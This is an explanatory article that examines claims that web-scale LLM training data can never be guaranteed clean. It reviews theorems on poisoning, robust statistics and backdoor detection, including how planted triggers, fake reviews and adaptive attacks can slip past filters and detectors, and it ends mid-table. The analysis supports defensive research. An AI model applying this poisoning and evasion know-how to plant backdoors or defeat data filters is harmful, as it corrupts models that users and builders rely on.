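# Can a Very Large Text Dataset Be Guaranteed Clean? The Limits of Automated Cleaning and What Defenders Can Achieve

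## What the claim says and where it comes from

A large language model learns to write by repeatedly predicting text in a collection of documents, most of them from the public web. These collections can contain billions of documents, too many for anyone to read, so their builders clean them by machine. Reading a billion documents at one minute each would take one person about 1,900 years without a break. Machine cleaning makes mistakes, and some people who publish on the web have commercial or political reasons to exploit them.

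Since 2023, a claim has circulated that nobody can ever guarantee that a very large text dataset is free of malicious or low-quality content. According to the claim, the obstacle is mathematical, so better engineering would not remove it. The claim goes back to a 2022 survey of theorems, but its meaning changed between the survey and the blogs that made it popular.

### From web page to training data

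The work starts with a crawler, a program that visits web pages, follows their links and saves what it finds. Many builders instead download the archive of Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes its crawls for anyone to use. A saved page is mostly code, so an extraction program strips out the markup, menus and advertising and keeps the running text. Next, simple rules drop pages that are very short, repeat one line many times, are in the wrong language or contain words from a blocklist. Deduplication software then compares documents, often by the short runs of words they share, and keeps one copy from each group that matches or nearly matches.

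The last step is usually a quality classifier. The builder trains a small model on examples of good text, such as encyclopaedia articles, and examples of ordinary web text. The classifier scores every document by how closely it resembles the good examples, and the builder discards documents that score below a cut-off. The order of the steps varies, and some builders skip steps or run them twice.

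The rules and the classifier are both filters, meaning that they automatically decide which documents stay in the dataset. A filter's recall is the share of bad documents it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of good documents it wrongly flags. A stricter cut-off usually raises both, so a builder who wants to catch more bad text usually has to throw away more good text.

None of these steps tests why somebody wrote a page. The rules check form, deduplication removes repeated text, and the classifier scores how closely a page resembles its examples, so a well-written falsehood that appears only once can pass all of them. This gap makes data poisoning possible, which means placing or altering training data to change how the trained model behaves. For instance, the maker of a mediocre product might spread flattering reviews across many sites in the hope that chatbots will later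 recommend it. Other attackers aim for a backdoor, which is behaviour that the model learns in training and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. A model with a backdoor behaves normally in every test that lacks the trigger, so its builder may well release it without noticing the backdoor.

### The survey and the two essays

In September 2022, El Mahdi El-Mhamdi, a university professor who also worked part-time at Google, and seven co-authors posted a survey of impossibility results, which they revised in 2023. Their thesis is that a large model cannot be highly accurate and also carry strong guarantees of security and privacy. High accuracy, they argue, seems to require memorising very large training sets. Much of that material comes from ordinary users, who differ greatly in how they write, and some comes from fake accounts. Known statistical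 limits on secure and private learning get worse as models grow and as contributors differ more. They present these limits as "a compelling case" against accurate models with strong guarantees. They base the thesis on theorems but do not present it as one.

Most people who know the claim met it in a shorter form. On 25 May 2023 the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *On the Poisoning of LLMs*, reprinted three paragraphs of an essay about ChatGPT without naming the essayist in his text. The essayist complained that OpenAI did not disclose how it vetted its training data. Once the company updated that data, the public would have only its word that it had done "a good enough job" of filtering out keyword manipulation and other attacks on the data. Doing so, the passage went on, was something that El-Mhamdi "posited is mathematically impossible". (Keyword manipulation means loading pages with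 chosen words in order to sway a machine that reads them, an old trick against search engines.)

The sentences come from *The poisoning of ChatGPT*, an essay by Baldur Bjarnason, a web developer in Iceland. He said in *Poisonings, Corporations, and other links*, a post on his own site, that he had written it for his newsletter. The newsletter's site, softwarecrisis.dev, lists it next to a second essay, *Google Bard is a glorious reinvention of black-hat SEO spam and keyword-stuffing*, which Bjarnason announced in a note of 15 May 2023. In it, he warned that Google's chatbot was open to the kind of manipulation that had plagued early search engines. The blog werd.io shared the essay's central passage, in which Bjarnason wrote that researchers had discovered that it is "probably mathematically impossible to secure the training data" for a model like GPT-4 or PaLM 2, then the newest models from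 OpenAI and Google.

Both statements come from one writer, although they look like independent reports of the same finding. They also differ. In the first essay, El-Mhamdi "posited" the impossibility, which makes it one researcher's hypothesis. In the second, researchers "discovered" it, which suggests an established result, but the word "probably" weakens the claim, because a proven theorem would not need that qualifier.

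The larger change is in what is supposed to be impossible. El-Mhamdi and his co-authors wrote about models that are both accurate and secure, whereas Bjarnason wrote first about filtering out attacks and then about securing the data. He dropped accuracy, which much of the original argument depends on. A model that learns nothing from its data is safe from poisoned data, and El-Mhamdi and his co-authors concede in a footnote that their result does not apply to such a model. Bjarnason also left out privacy, which takes up about half of the mathematics in their survey.

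In the second essay, Bjarnason added that Google had tried to censor the paper, that this eventually led El-Mhamdi to leave, and that the updated paper now contained what its authors had wanted to say all along. The first two claims are fairly well supported. According to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times report from spring 2023, Google refused in January 2022 to let El-Mhamdi publish. Its reviewers asked for substantial changes, and he declined to make them and released the paper through École Polytechnique in France. He resigned in 2023, citing "research censorship" as part of his reason. "Censorship" is therefore El-Mhamdi's own word, and the article includes no reply from Google about this particular paper.

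The third part is doubtful. If El-Mhamdi refused the changes and published elsewhere, he did not need a later revision to speak freely. One version of the survey already has a footnote in which the authors complain that Google's approval system had long stalled the paper. That version probably predates ChatGPT, since its examples of conversational systems are Siri, Alexa and Microsoft's Xiaoice. It ends with a call for a moratorium on developing and selling such models at scale. The quarrel doesn't affect whether the theorems are correct, though it probably helped the claim spread.

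### Three goals inside one phrase

"Securing the training data" can mean several things, and a proof that one of them is out of reach may leave the others untouched.

- Certifying the data. A certificate is a proof, under stated assumptions, that a dataset or a trained model has a given property. Here the property is that no document in the set falls under a stated definition of bad content. A single surviving document makes the certificate false.
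- Removing most of the bad content. This is a matter of degree, and recall and the false positive rate measure it.
- Guaranteeing the model's behaviour although some bad content remains in the data.

Suppose attackers have planted 100,000 documents in a hypothetical dataset of one billion. The builder runs a filter with 99 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false positive rate. It removes 99,000 of the planted documents and leaves 1,000, and it also discards about ten million good ones. The builder cannot certify the dataset as clean, because planted documents remain, but removal has still gone well if the builder can spare the ten million good documents.

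Now suppose the builder uses certified training, which provably prevents a bounded number of poisoned examples from changing a given prediction. If the bound for some prediction is 2,000 documents, the 1,000 surviving poisoned documents cannot change that prediction, whatever they contain. The builder then has a valid guarantee about the model's output, even though the dataset is not clean. The guarantee would not hold if the bound were 500, and real bounds may be far smaller than either figure.

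In the example, the builder has to know that no more than 2,000 planted documents survived filtering, and a recall figure from tests on known spam cannot establish that. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs documents to pass it, may get nearly all of them through a filter that caught 99 per cent of last year's attacks. The guarantee therefore needs a separate assumption about how many documents an attacker could have planted. This is still a much weaker requirement than a dataset with no bad documents at all.

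Successfully cleaning the data also does not guarantee that the model will behave well. Removing 99 per cent of the poisoned text achieves little if the remaining 1 per cent is enough for the attack to work. A model trained only on true sentences can still produce false ones, because it recombines the text it was trained on.

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors were working on the third goal. Their poisoning theorem limits how closely any procedure can estimate the average of honest contributors' data when some contributors lie. This partly supports Bjarnason's reading, because "any procedure" includes one that filters before averaging, so under the theorem's assumptions no filter can reduce the worst-case error to zero. But the theorem bounds the error in an estimate, not the number of bad documents a filter must leave behind, and it does not rule out that a filter could remove all of them from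 a particular dataset.

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors made a milder claim about cleaning than the one now attributed to him. They considered training an algorithm on human judgements to label sensitive texts and output a cleaned dataset, but concluded that no reliable and robust way to do this currently exists. They thought attempts to remove private information from training data were "unlikely" to give strong privacy guarantees. They also called for investment in large, open and secure datasets "with certified quality", which suggests they did not believe they had proved certification impossible.

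### A definition before an algorithm

For the purposes of a certificate, a dataset is clean if it contains none of the content that a stated definition excludes, which might be malicious, false, illegal or low-quality text. These categories overlap less than the word "clean" suggests, so a proof about one may not hold for another.

Whether a text is "malicious" depends on why somebody placed it. Suppose two people post the same sentence recommending a piece of software. One likes the software, while the other works for its maker and wants chatbots to repeat the recommendation. Only the second post is poisoning. A filter that receives only the text must either keep both posts and miss the poison, or drop both and lose an honest opinion. More computing power will not help, because the difference between the posts is not in the text. To separate them, a defender needs other evidence, such as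 provenance, the record of where a document came from and whether it has changed since. Even with a perfect record of who posted the sentence and when, the defender still has to infer the motive.

El-Mhamdi and his co-authors point out that authentic users, with no thought of any model, also write plenty of hate speech, bullying and misinformation. Removing every attacker's document from a dataset would leave all of that in place, and removing all hateful and false text could still leave an attacker's documents if they were polite and factually accurate.

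Whether text is "low-quality" depends on what the builder wants the data for. A forum thread full of slang and spelling mistakes is poor training data for a model that should write like an encyclopaedia, but good training data for one that should understand teenagers. Abusive messages don't belong in the training data of a children's tutor, but a builder training an abuse detector needs them. The builder of a quality classifier decides what counts as good by choosing the examples of good text, and the classifier's score measures how closely other text resembles those examples.

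Whether a text is illegal depends on the country, and whether it is false depends on the state of the world and sometimes on the date. A page that names the current prime minister may be accurate in March and wrong in May.

For some definitions of bad content, certification is easy. A builder can prove that no document contains any of ten thousand listed strings by searching the whole dataset once. With a list of approved publishers and their cryptographic keys, a builder can also prove that every document carries a valid signature from one of them, provided that nobody has stolen a key or broken the signature scheme. Both certificates are possible for a dataset of any size, so the claim is false if it covers every possible definition of bad content. Neither certificate rules out poisoning, however, because an attacker can avoid the listed strings and an approved publisher can host an attacker's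 comment. The serious version of the claim concerns definitions that refer to intent, truth or the eventual effect on a model. Proving it would require choosing such a definition and specifying what the filter is allowed to see and how much the attacker can do.

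## Statistical proofs: how differences among honest writers leave room for manipulation

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022), the survey behind the claim, presents a poisoning theorem about averages, which seem far removed from cleaning text. The minimum error in the theorem rises with heterogeneity, meaning how much honest contributors' data differ from one another.

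### Why averages matter for training

A language model is a formula with a very large number of values, called parameters, that training adjusts in small steps. At each step, the training program measures how badly the model predicts a user's text, a score called the loss, and calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect that score. The resulting list, with one number per parameter, is called a gradient. The program averages the gradients from many users' texts and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Text influences the model only through these averages, so a poisoner who can shift them at every step can steer the training. A defender who could always recover the average of the honest users' gradients could train as if the poisoners were absent.

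Conversely, a training method that worked for every possible loss and resisted any small group of poisoners would also provide a poison-proof way to compute averages. Suppose each user has a list of numbers, and define that user's loss as the squared distance between the parameters and the list. The parameters with the lowest total loss are then exactly the average of the lists. An impossibility result for averaging therefore rules out such a training method too. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2020), in *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle (Decentralized, Byzantine, Heterogeneous, Asynchronous and Nonconvex Learning)*, proved both directions, with almost no loss of accuracy in either.

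This means no training method can be safe for every loss. A language model is trained with one particular loss, which could in principle be easier to protect than the squared distance used in the proof. In the survey, El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim only that training a large model is "unlikely to be easier" than averaging.

The two problems also differ in what a poisoner can submit. In the averaging problem, a poisoner may submit any list of numbers, but on the web a poisoner submits text, and the builder's own program computes the gradient from it. Perhaps no text produces the most harmful gradients. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) showed in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that this restriction gives little protection in one setting, where a system learns a personal model for each user alongside a shared one. If an attacker can push the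 shared model to some target by sending false gradients that settle down over time, a poisoned dataset can push it just as far. The proof requires convex (bowl-shaped) losses, so it does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex.

Two years later, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) proved a limit for poisoned data directly in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. If f of n contributors supply poisoned data, no gradient-based method of the usual kind can guarantee a final loss closer to the minimum than a constant times (f/n) · ζ²/μ, where ζ² measures how much honest contributors' gradients differ and μ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. A known robust method reaches this error up to a constant factor, so the limit cannot be raised by more than that factor. The proof covers some non-convex losses but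 not all.

### One dataset, two possible honest groups

The survey's theorem assumes N users, of whom f are poisoners. Each user submits a vector, or list of numbers, and no vector is longer than a radius Δ. The defender receives all N vectors and wants to know the average of the N − f honest users' vectors.

Suppose there are ten users, one of them a poisoner, with a radius of 1 and a single number per user. Nine users send −1 and one sends +1. If the poisoner sent +1, the honest average is −1. If the poisoner sent −1, the honest group is eight users at −1 and one at +1, with an average of −7/9. The defender sees the same ten numbers in both cases and must give the same answer. The two averages are 2/9 apart, so any answer is wrong by at least 1/9 in one of the cases.

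| Defender's answer | Error if the +1 is poison | Error if the +1 is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Average everything: −0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Drop the odd one out: −1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Split the difference: −0.89 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Discarding outliers works well against a crude poisoner, but it also excludes honest users with unusual views. In their 2020 paper, El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their own algorithms have this limitation and may discard minorities.

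The general proof makes the same argument with variables. N − f users are at distance Δ from zero in some direction, and f users are at distance Δ in the opposite direction. The smaller group may be the poisoners, or it may be honest while f members of the larger group are poisoners. The two possible honest averages are 2fΔ/(N − f) apart, so the error is at least fΔ/(N − f) in one of the two cases. El-Mhamdi and colleagues state the result for the squared error, with a slightly weaker constant.

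The number of users affects the minimum error only by changing the share of poisoners. With 900 users at −1, 100 at +1 and 100 poisoners, the minimum error is still 1/9, and it is the same for a billion users if a tenth of them are poisoners. If the number of poisoners stays fixed while the number of honest users grows, the minimum error shrinks. The theorem therefore doesn't support the popular version of the claim, which attributes the problem to the size of the dataset.

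A defender who enforces the radius and then takes the plain average is already within a factor of two of the best worst-case guarantee. Poisoners supply f of the N vectors, and each of those is at most 2Δ from the honest average, so they can move the plain average by at most 2fΔ/N, which is less than twice the theorem's minimum error. Without the radius, a single vector of unlimited length could move the plain average anywhere.

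Finally, the proof assumes that the defender has only the vectors. If the defender knew from another record that the user who sent +1 was genuine, that would rule out the first situation and the argument would fail.

### The example with a trillion parameters

El-Mhamdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a model that has 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in every thousand. They conclude that the squared distance between the estimated and the true honest average cannot be made smaller than 10⁶.

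The arithmetic assumes that the radius Δ grows like the square root of the number of parameters, which happens if a typical entry in a user's vector has a size of about 1. With 10¹² entries, the radius is then 10⁶. Multiplying by f/(N − f), which is 1/999, gives a minimum error of about 1,000, and squaring that gives about a million.

An error of 1,000 inside a ball of radius 1,000,000 is a relative error of 0.1 per cent, the same as the share of poisoners. If the error is spread evenly, it changes each entry by about 0.001, when a typical entry is about 1. The squared error of 1,000,000 looks alarming mainly because it is squared and quoted without the radius. If gradients did not get longer as models grew, the radius would stay at 1 and the same formula would give a minimum error of 0.001.

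Chance alone produces errors of the same length. If honest vectors have a trillion entries that each vary by about 1, the average of a million honest vectors misses the true average by about √(10¹²/10⁶), which is again 1,000. Real training runs average over far fewer documents at each step and still work. But chance errors point in a new direction each time and largely cancel over many steps, while a poisoner can push in the same direction every time.

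The 0.1 per cent figure therefore does not prove safety either. Late in training, honest users' gradients point in different directions and almost cancel, so their average becomes very short even though individual gradients may still be long. An error of 1,000 can then be tiny compared with the individual gradients but larger than their average. From that point, the poisoners largely determine how the parameters change. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accounted for this in their 2020 definition of successful training, which requires a method to bring the honest average gradient below a fixed fraction of the largest difference between honest users' gradients. Even in a network that delivers every message on time, no method can get that fraction below f/(N − f).

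An average over all users can also hide poisoners' complete control of a narrow topic. Among a million users, there might be a thousand poisoners and only ten honest users who ever mention an obscure accounting program. If every poisoner writes about the program, they outnumber the honest writers on that topic by a hundred to one. What the model learns about the program may then come almost entirely from the poisoners, although they are only 0.1 per cent of users. Conversely, an error of 1,000 spread over parameters that barely affect the output might make no noticeable difference. The theorem measures only the distance between lists of numbers, so it cannot be used to tell which of these will happen.

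El-Mhamdi and colleagues regard one malicious user in a thousand as extremely optimistic, and note that Facebook removed about six billion fake accounts in 2019. The minimum error climbs quickly with the share of poisoners, from 11 per cent of the radius at one in ten to 43 per cent at three in ten. But the number of deleted accounts is weak evidence of what share of the text in a training set comes from fake accounts that survived.

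### An older limit on learning to classify

The same style of proof is much older than language models. In *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, Kearns and Li studied a learner that must find a yes-or-no rule from labelled examples. Most examples are correct, but with some fixed probability an adversary replaces an example with anything it likes. The adversary knows the true rule and everything the learner has done so far. Kearns and Li proved that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if the rate of malicious examples is below ε/(1 + ε). They conclude that 90 per cent accuracy requires fewer than about 10 per cent of the examples to be malicious.

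This applies to cleaning more directly than the theorem about averages, because a quality classifier is a yes-or-no rule learned from examples. An attacker who can insert pages into those examples can attack the filter before it screens any documents.

A simplified version of the proof uses 110 examples. Suppose two candidate rules agree on every page except one standard licence notice, which one rule marks as good and the other as bad. The notice appears ten times among 100 honest examples, correctly labelled. The attacker adds ten more copies with the opposite label. The builder now has ten copies marked good and ten marked bad, and would have the same collection if the other rule were correct. The builder therefore cannot tell which label is right, and a filter that uses the wrong one errs on 10 per cent of honest pages. The attacker supplied 10 of the 110 examples, or 9.1 per cent (0.1/1.1).

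Collecting more examples does not help, since the two piles of notices grow together. Even when the rate of malicious examples is below the limit, halving the gap between the two at least doubles the number of examples a learner may need, according to *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*.

A learner can nearly reach the limit by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest examples, and it can do better if it is allowed to make random choices. A filter that keeps the licence notice at random half the time is wrong about it half the time under either rule, so its error is 5 per cent instead of 10. Researchers had known since 1999 that no learner can beat this halved error. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) presents a method that reaches it with a reasonable number of examples.

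Blanc also showed that a learner needs to toss coins only when some inputs, like the notice, recur often. When no single input makes up a noticeable share of the data, the learner can fix the coin tosses in advance and get nearly the same accuracy from an ordinary rule. A deduplicated web dataset should contain few inputs that recur often, so the halved error is probably the more relevant figure for a text filter. That error is still proportional to the attacker's share when the share is small.

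### What robust statistics can guarantee

The theorem about averages requires only that honest users fall within the radius, so they may be arranged inside it in whatever way suits the poisoners. Statisticians get much better guarantees by assuming a little more about the honest data.

*Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) considers honest data with bounded covariance, meaning that the standard deviation of the honest vectors along any single direction is at most some number σ. Even if an adversary inspects all the vectors and replaces a fraction ε of them, an efficient algorithm can recover the honest average to within a constant times σ√ε. The number of parameters does not appear in this bound. With σ equal to 1 and one poisoned vector in a thousand, σ√ε is about 0.03. By comparison, the error was 1,000 in the survey's example,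 which had vectors of the same typical length.

The improvement comes from examining vectors together instead of one at a time. With a trillion parameters, honest vectors typically lie about a million from their own average, so a poisoned vector at that distance can't be identified by distance alone. Poisoned vectors that point in random directions mostly cancel and do little damage. To shift the average by 1,000, they have to point in the same direction, which makes them detectable as a group. If a thousandth of the vectors are each a million away in the same direction, they add about 10⁹ to the variance along that direction, where honest vectors contribute at most 1.

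The algorithm therefore searches for the direction with the largest variance. If the variance there is suspiciously high, the algorithm removes or down-weights the vectors that lie furthest out along it, then searches again. The procedure also removes some honest vectors, but on average it removes at least as many poisoned ones. It stops when no direction has too much variance. Poisoned vectors may well remain at that point, but the resulting average is still provably good. Diakonikolas and Kane stress that leaving them in is acceptable, since only the "consequential outliers" have to go.

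This result agrees with the survey's theorem wherever both apply, and the two differ only in what they assume about honest users. In the survey's worst case, the thousandth of users on the far side may be honest. If they are, honest vectors have a variance of about 4 × 10⁹ along that one direction, so σ is about 63,000 and σ√ε is about 2,000, which matches the distance between the two possible honest averages in the survey's example. The defender can do very well when honest users differ in a trillion small, unrelated ways, but cannot tell a conspiracy from a small honest group that differs from everyone else in one consistent way.

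The σ√ε error is also the best possible under this assumption. If a fraction ε of honest users lies σ/√ε away from the rest, the standard deviation is about σ and the honest average moves by σ√ε. An adversary who controls the same fraction of users can invent such a group or erase it.

The better guarantee requires far more data. Diakonikolas and Kane give a requirement of roughly d/ε vectors, where d is the number of parameters and ε is the fraction of vectors that are poisoned. For a trillion parameters and one poisoned vector in a thousand, that is 10¹⁵ vectors. A dataset of a billion documents, with one vector each, would be a million times too small. Part of this requirement would remain without poisoning, because even an average of clean vectors needs about as many vectors as parameters before its chance error falls to σ.

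The methods work on more modest problems. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) brought the amount of data they need close to the theoretical minimum and reported state-of-the-art results on synthetic and real data.

A builder can also apply the algorithm to gradients during training, estimating the honest average again at each step. Diakonikolas and Kane explain that training then reaches a point where the honest average gradient is of order √ε, even for non-convex losses. The result assumes that the covariance of honest gradients stays bounded at every parameter setting training might visit. Language data may not meet this condition. In the survey, El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite work in which the lengths of gradients from text followed a power law, so that a few were far longer than the rest. With tails that heavy, σ may be very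 large or may not exist.

### How much web writers differ

El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility result does not apply when honest data are homogeneous. If most users are honest, and each honest user supplies plenty of text drawn independently from the same distribution, a builder can train securely despite the poisoners. With enough text from each person, honest users' gradients become nearly identical, so the defender can follow the majority. In their 2020 paper, they prove that the remaining gradient can then be made arbitrarily small.

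Kearns and Li also assumed that honest examples come from a single source, but they still found a limit. Their result differs because their examples arrive without names. A defender who knows which examples came from which user can outvote a poisoner, but without that information has to judge each example by itself. Secure training on homogeneous data therefore depends on knowing who wrote what and having a lot of text from each writer, and a web crawl rarely provides both.

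The survey argues that web text is not homogeneous. Software can often identify an author from writing style alone, which would be impossible if everybody wrote alike. Two honest users will also complete "my name is" or "vaccines are" in different ways, and collecting more text from each of them will not remove the difference.

Even users with identical habits would look different in small samples. Someone who types 300 words a day, the survey's figure, produces about 1.1 million words in ten years. If each word counts as a data point, the survey's formula for chance variation implies that a gradient computed from that text for a trillion-parameter model would differ from the writer's long-run average by nearly 1,000σ.

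This is convincing evidence that heterogeneity is not zero, but it reveals little about the size of that heterogeneity in the units that the theorems use, because software can recognise an author from small but consistent habits. Also, not every disagreement gives attackers an opening. In one of the survey's examples, some users would finish a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with Roger Federer and others with Rafael Nadal. A language model can represent both groups by giving each name a probability. If everybody writes about tennis equally often, one poisoner in a thousand can shift those probabilities by only about 0.1 percentage points.

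How the differences are arranged probably matters more than their total. The web contains many small communities that consistently differ from everyone else, such as writers in a minority language or players who post games in chess notation. They resemble the small honest group in the survey's worst case, so web text as a whole is unlikely to have a low σ in every direction.

Differences among honest contributors also affect which kind of poisoning does the most damage. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) compared wholly fake contributors with honest contributors who each have a few corrupted items, and found that only the damage from fake contributors grows with these differences. When the differences are large, a given share of bad data does more harm if it comes from fake accounts than if it is scattered through genuine ones.

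Experiments have turned out better than the early theory suggested. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), three of whom had also signed the survey, called the lower bounds for heterogeneous data "essentially vacuous" and a poor match for practice. Those bounds assumed a fixed limit on how much honest participants' gradients differ, whatever the model's parameters. Even fitting a straight line can break that assumption. In their example, one participant's gradient grows with the parameter while another's is always zero, so the difference has no limit. They then trained such a model with seven honest participants, each holding one distinct data point, and three malicious ones. A robust training method withstood four known attacks, although the existing theory could not explain why.

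Their replacement lets the differences grow with the average gradient, at a rate B. The new limit matches the experiments better, but it also lowers the largest share of poisoners that any method can withstand, from one half to 1/(2 + B²). Above that threshold, the worst-case error has no upper limit. The threshold is one in six at B = 2, and one in a thousand, the share of poisoners in the survey's example, at a B of about 32. A builder would have to measure B during training to find out which side of the threshold a language model is on.

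## Detection proofs: when bad data cannot be told from ordinary data

The theorems about averages limit how well a defender can cancel out the effect of poison. A more basic question for a certifier is whether a dataset contains any poison at all. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) framed this question as a statistical test in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* and proved that no detector can succeed against every possible attack.

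### Four detectors

In the test, a fair coin flip determines whether an attacker acts. If the attacker does not act, all N examples in the training set come from the clean distribution, which gives the probability of every possible example when only honest sources contribute. If the attacker acts, each example has a probability γ of coming from the attacker's distribution instead. The detector must identify whether the attacker acted, and its error is the probability of a wrong answer. Guessing gives an error of 50 per cent. Pichler and colleagues wrote about backdoors, but the test does not depend on triggers, so it covers any planted data.

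They compare four detectors, which receive more and more information:

- the trained model and some clean examples
- the training dataset and some clean examples
- the training dataset and the exact clean distribution
- the training dataset, the exact clean distribution and the attacker's distribution

Nobody knows the exact probability of every possible web page, so someone certifying a web dataset has only the dataset and perhaps some trusted texts, like the detector with clean examples. Any limit on a detector that knows the clean distribution also applies to the certifier, because extra information cannot make the best possible detector worse.

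A certifier that refuses every dataset never approves a poisoned one, but in the test it would be wrong about every clean dataset, so its error would be 50 per cent. To beat guessing, a certifier has to approve clean datasets more often than poisoned ones.

### If the defender knew the attack

The total variation distance (TV) between the clean distribution and the attacker's limits how well even the best-informed detector can distinguish them. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of texts. For example, if 45 per cent of one author's texts and 55 per cent of another's contain the word "however", and no other set of texts gives a larger difference, the distance is 0.1. TV ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no texts in common.

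Pichler and colleagues prove that

error ≥ 1/2 − (γN/2) · TV

where γN is the expected number of poisoned examples. Each of these can reduce the error by at most half the distance, and at best the reductions add up.

Suppose there are 250 poisoned documents, a number that has been enough to plant a backdoor in training experiments, and the defender accepts an error of 5 per cent. By the formula, 0.05 ≥ 0.5 − 125 · TV, so the distance must be at least 0.0036. By itself, this is a weak requirement. If every poisoned document contains a trigger phrase that hardly ever occurs elsewhere, the distance is close to 1. The right-hand side is then far below zero, so the formula does not rule out any error rate.

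The formula overstates what a detector can do, because it ignores the ordinary variation in which poison can hide. Suppose one web page in a hundred recommends a product, and an attacker adds 250 pages that read exactly like those to a dataset of a billion. The distance is 0.99, since all of the attacker's pages recommend a product and only 1 per cent of ordinary pages do. But a clean dataset of this size contains about ten million such pages, give or take about 3,100 by chance. Another 250 make almost no difference, so even a detector that knows both distributions is wrong about 48 per cent of the time.

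In a dataset of one million pages, the best detector would be wrong only about 11 per cent of the time with the same 250 poisoned pages. So if the number of poisoned pages stays fixed, adding honest data can make their presence harder to detect, even though it dilutes their influence on an average.

Poison about a rare subject is easier to notice. If a clean dataset would contain about 100 pages on some accounting program, give or take about ten by chance, then 250 poisoned pages would stand out. But the defender sees only the total of 350, and needs another source to know that about 100 is normal.

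### If the attack is unknown

Pichler and colleagues prove their main theorem for a detector that knows the clean distribution exactly but not the attacker's. They consider only attacks whose distribution is at least 1 − β away from the clean one. With β = 0.01, the distance must be at least 0.99, which excludes attacks that closely imitate clean data overall. Even so, if the set of possible examples is infinite, for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack on which it does no better than guessing.

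The proof assumes that every possible text is equally likely in clean data. The attacker secretly picks 1 per cent of all possible texts at random and takes every poisoned document from that list. Anyone with the list could spot the attack easily. Without it, each poisoned document looks like any other random text, and the only clue is repetition, because two draws from a shorter list are more likely to match. If the attacker never uses the same entry twice, the poisoned dataset follows exactly the same distribution as a clean one.

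Repeats are rare until the number of documents approaches the square root of the length of the list. (For the same reason, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday, although there are 365 days to choose from.) When the number of possible examples is finite, the theorem gives a minimum dataset size for any detector with error α:

N ≥ (ln 2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/2α) )

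Here |X| is the number of possible examples. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads), there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁷⁰, possible texts of 100 tokens. With β = 0.01 and an error of 5 per cent, the detector would need at least 10²³⁴ documents, far more than the 10⁹ in a dataset of a billion.

This bound does not depend on the share of poisoned documents or the number of clean examples. It therefore holds even if every document comes from the attacker, and collecting more trusted text would not help. Pichler and colleagues calculated the bound for well-known datasets, with an error of 10 per cent and β = 0.001. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, the bound is 10³⁶⁹⁷ examples. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, it is about ten.

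Detection becomes possible when there are few possible records. Pichler and colleagues prove this with a detector that counts how often each record occurs and compares the counts with the clean distribution. By their formula, if there are ten possible records and one record in a hundred is poisoned, a dataset of about three million records is enough for an error of 5 per cent.

### How far the worst case is from real text

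The proof assumes clean data in which every sequence of tokens is equally likely. Nearly all such sequences are gibberish, so no web crawl looks like this. But detection would be impractical even without the gibberish. If a writer had only four plausible choices for each token, there would be about 10⁶⁰ plausible texts of 100 tokens, and by the same formula the detector would need about 10²⁹ documents.

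The attack is less realistic than the clean data. The texts on the secret list have nothing in common except that the attacker picked them. As long as no entry repeats, training on the poisoned dataset produces the same models with the same probabilities as training on a clean one, so the undetectable poison also has no effect. The theorem allows this because it requires only that the attacker's distribution differ from the clean one, not that the attack work.

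An attack that changes a model in a chosen way must contain a pattern that training can learn. A detector may be able to find that pattern too, unless finding it requires a secret key, as with some cryptographic backdoors. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) takes this approach and presents a method with a provable detection rate for a data source that was clean at some earlier time. However, it says that assumptions about how poison affects a model may be unavoidable.

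Pichler and colleagues say their work does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, and they point to methods that have succeeded. Their work concerns universal detectors, which assume nothing about the attacker. They also prove that if the possible distributions are restricted enough that a detector can learn from clean examples to recognise foreign data, a certifier with enough clean examples does nearly as well as a detector that knows the attack.

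A restriction on the attacker helps only if the attacker follows it. In a small example, Pichler and colleagues built a detector that reduces each data point to a single number and checks whether those numbers follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knew how the detector calculated the number could poison about half of the 150 points and move the classifier's decision boundary without triggering the detector, because the numbers still followed the curve.

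### Planted hats and natural tennis balls

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) examine the assumptions behind practical detectors in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*. They argue that a trigger is another feature of the data, and that no method can separate planted features from natural ones without assuming something about the data or the attack. They support this with demonstrations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, but offer no formal proof.

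For a planted trigger, they pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats and kept the correct labels. The pictures looked fairly realistic, and a model trained on them leaned towards answering "cat" when someone added a hat to a picture of something else. For a natural trigger, they used a model trained on the original, unaltered ImageNet. Adding a small tennis ball to another photograph was enough to make the model answer "tennis ball".

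Both models have the same weakness and differ only in how it arose. Whether the original ImageNet is clean depends on the definition. No attacker placed anything in the dataset, but a small addition to an input can still control the answer of the model trained on it.

Khaddaj and colleagues identify the assumption behind each of four families of defence, and a way to violate it.

| What the defence examines | What it assumes | What defeats it |
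|---|---|---|
| The model's internal representation of each example | Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups | An adaptive attacker who makes the groups overlap |
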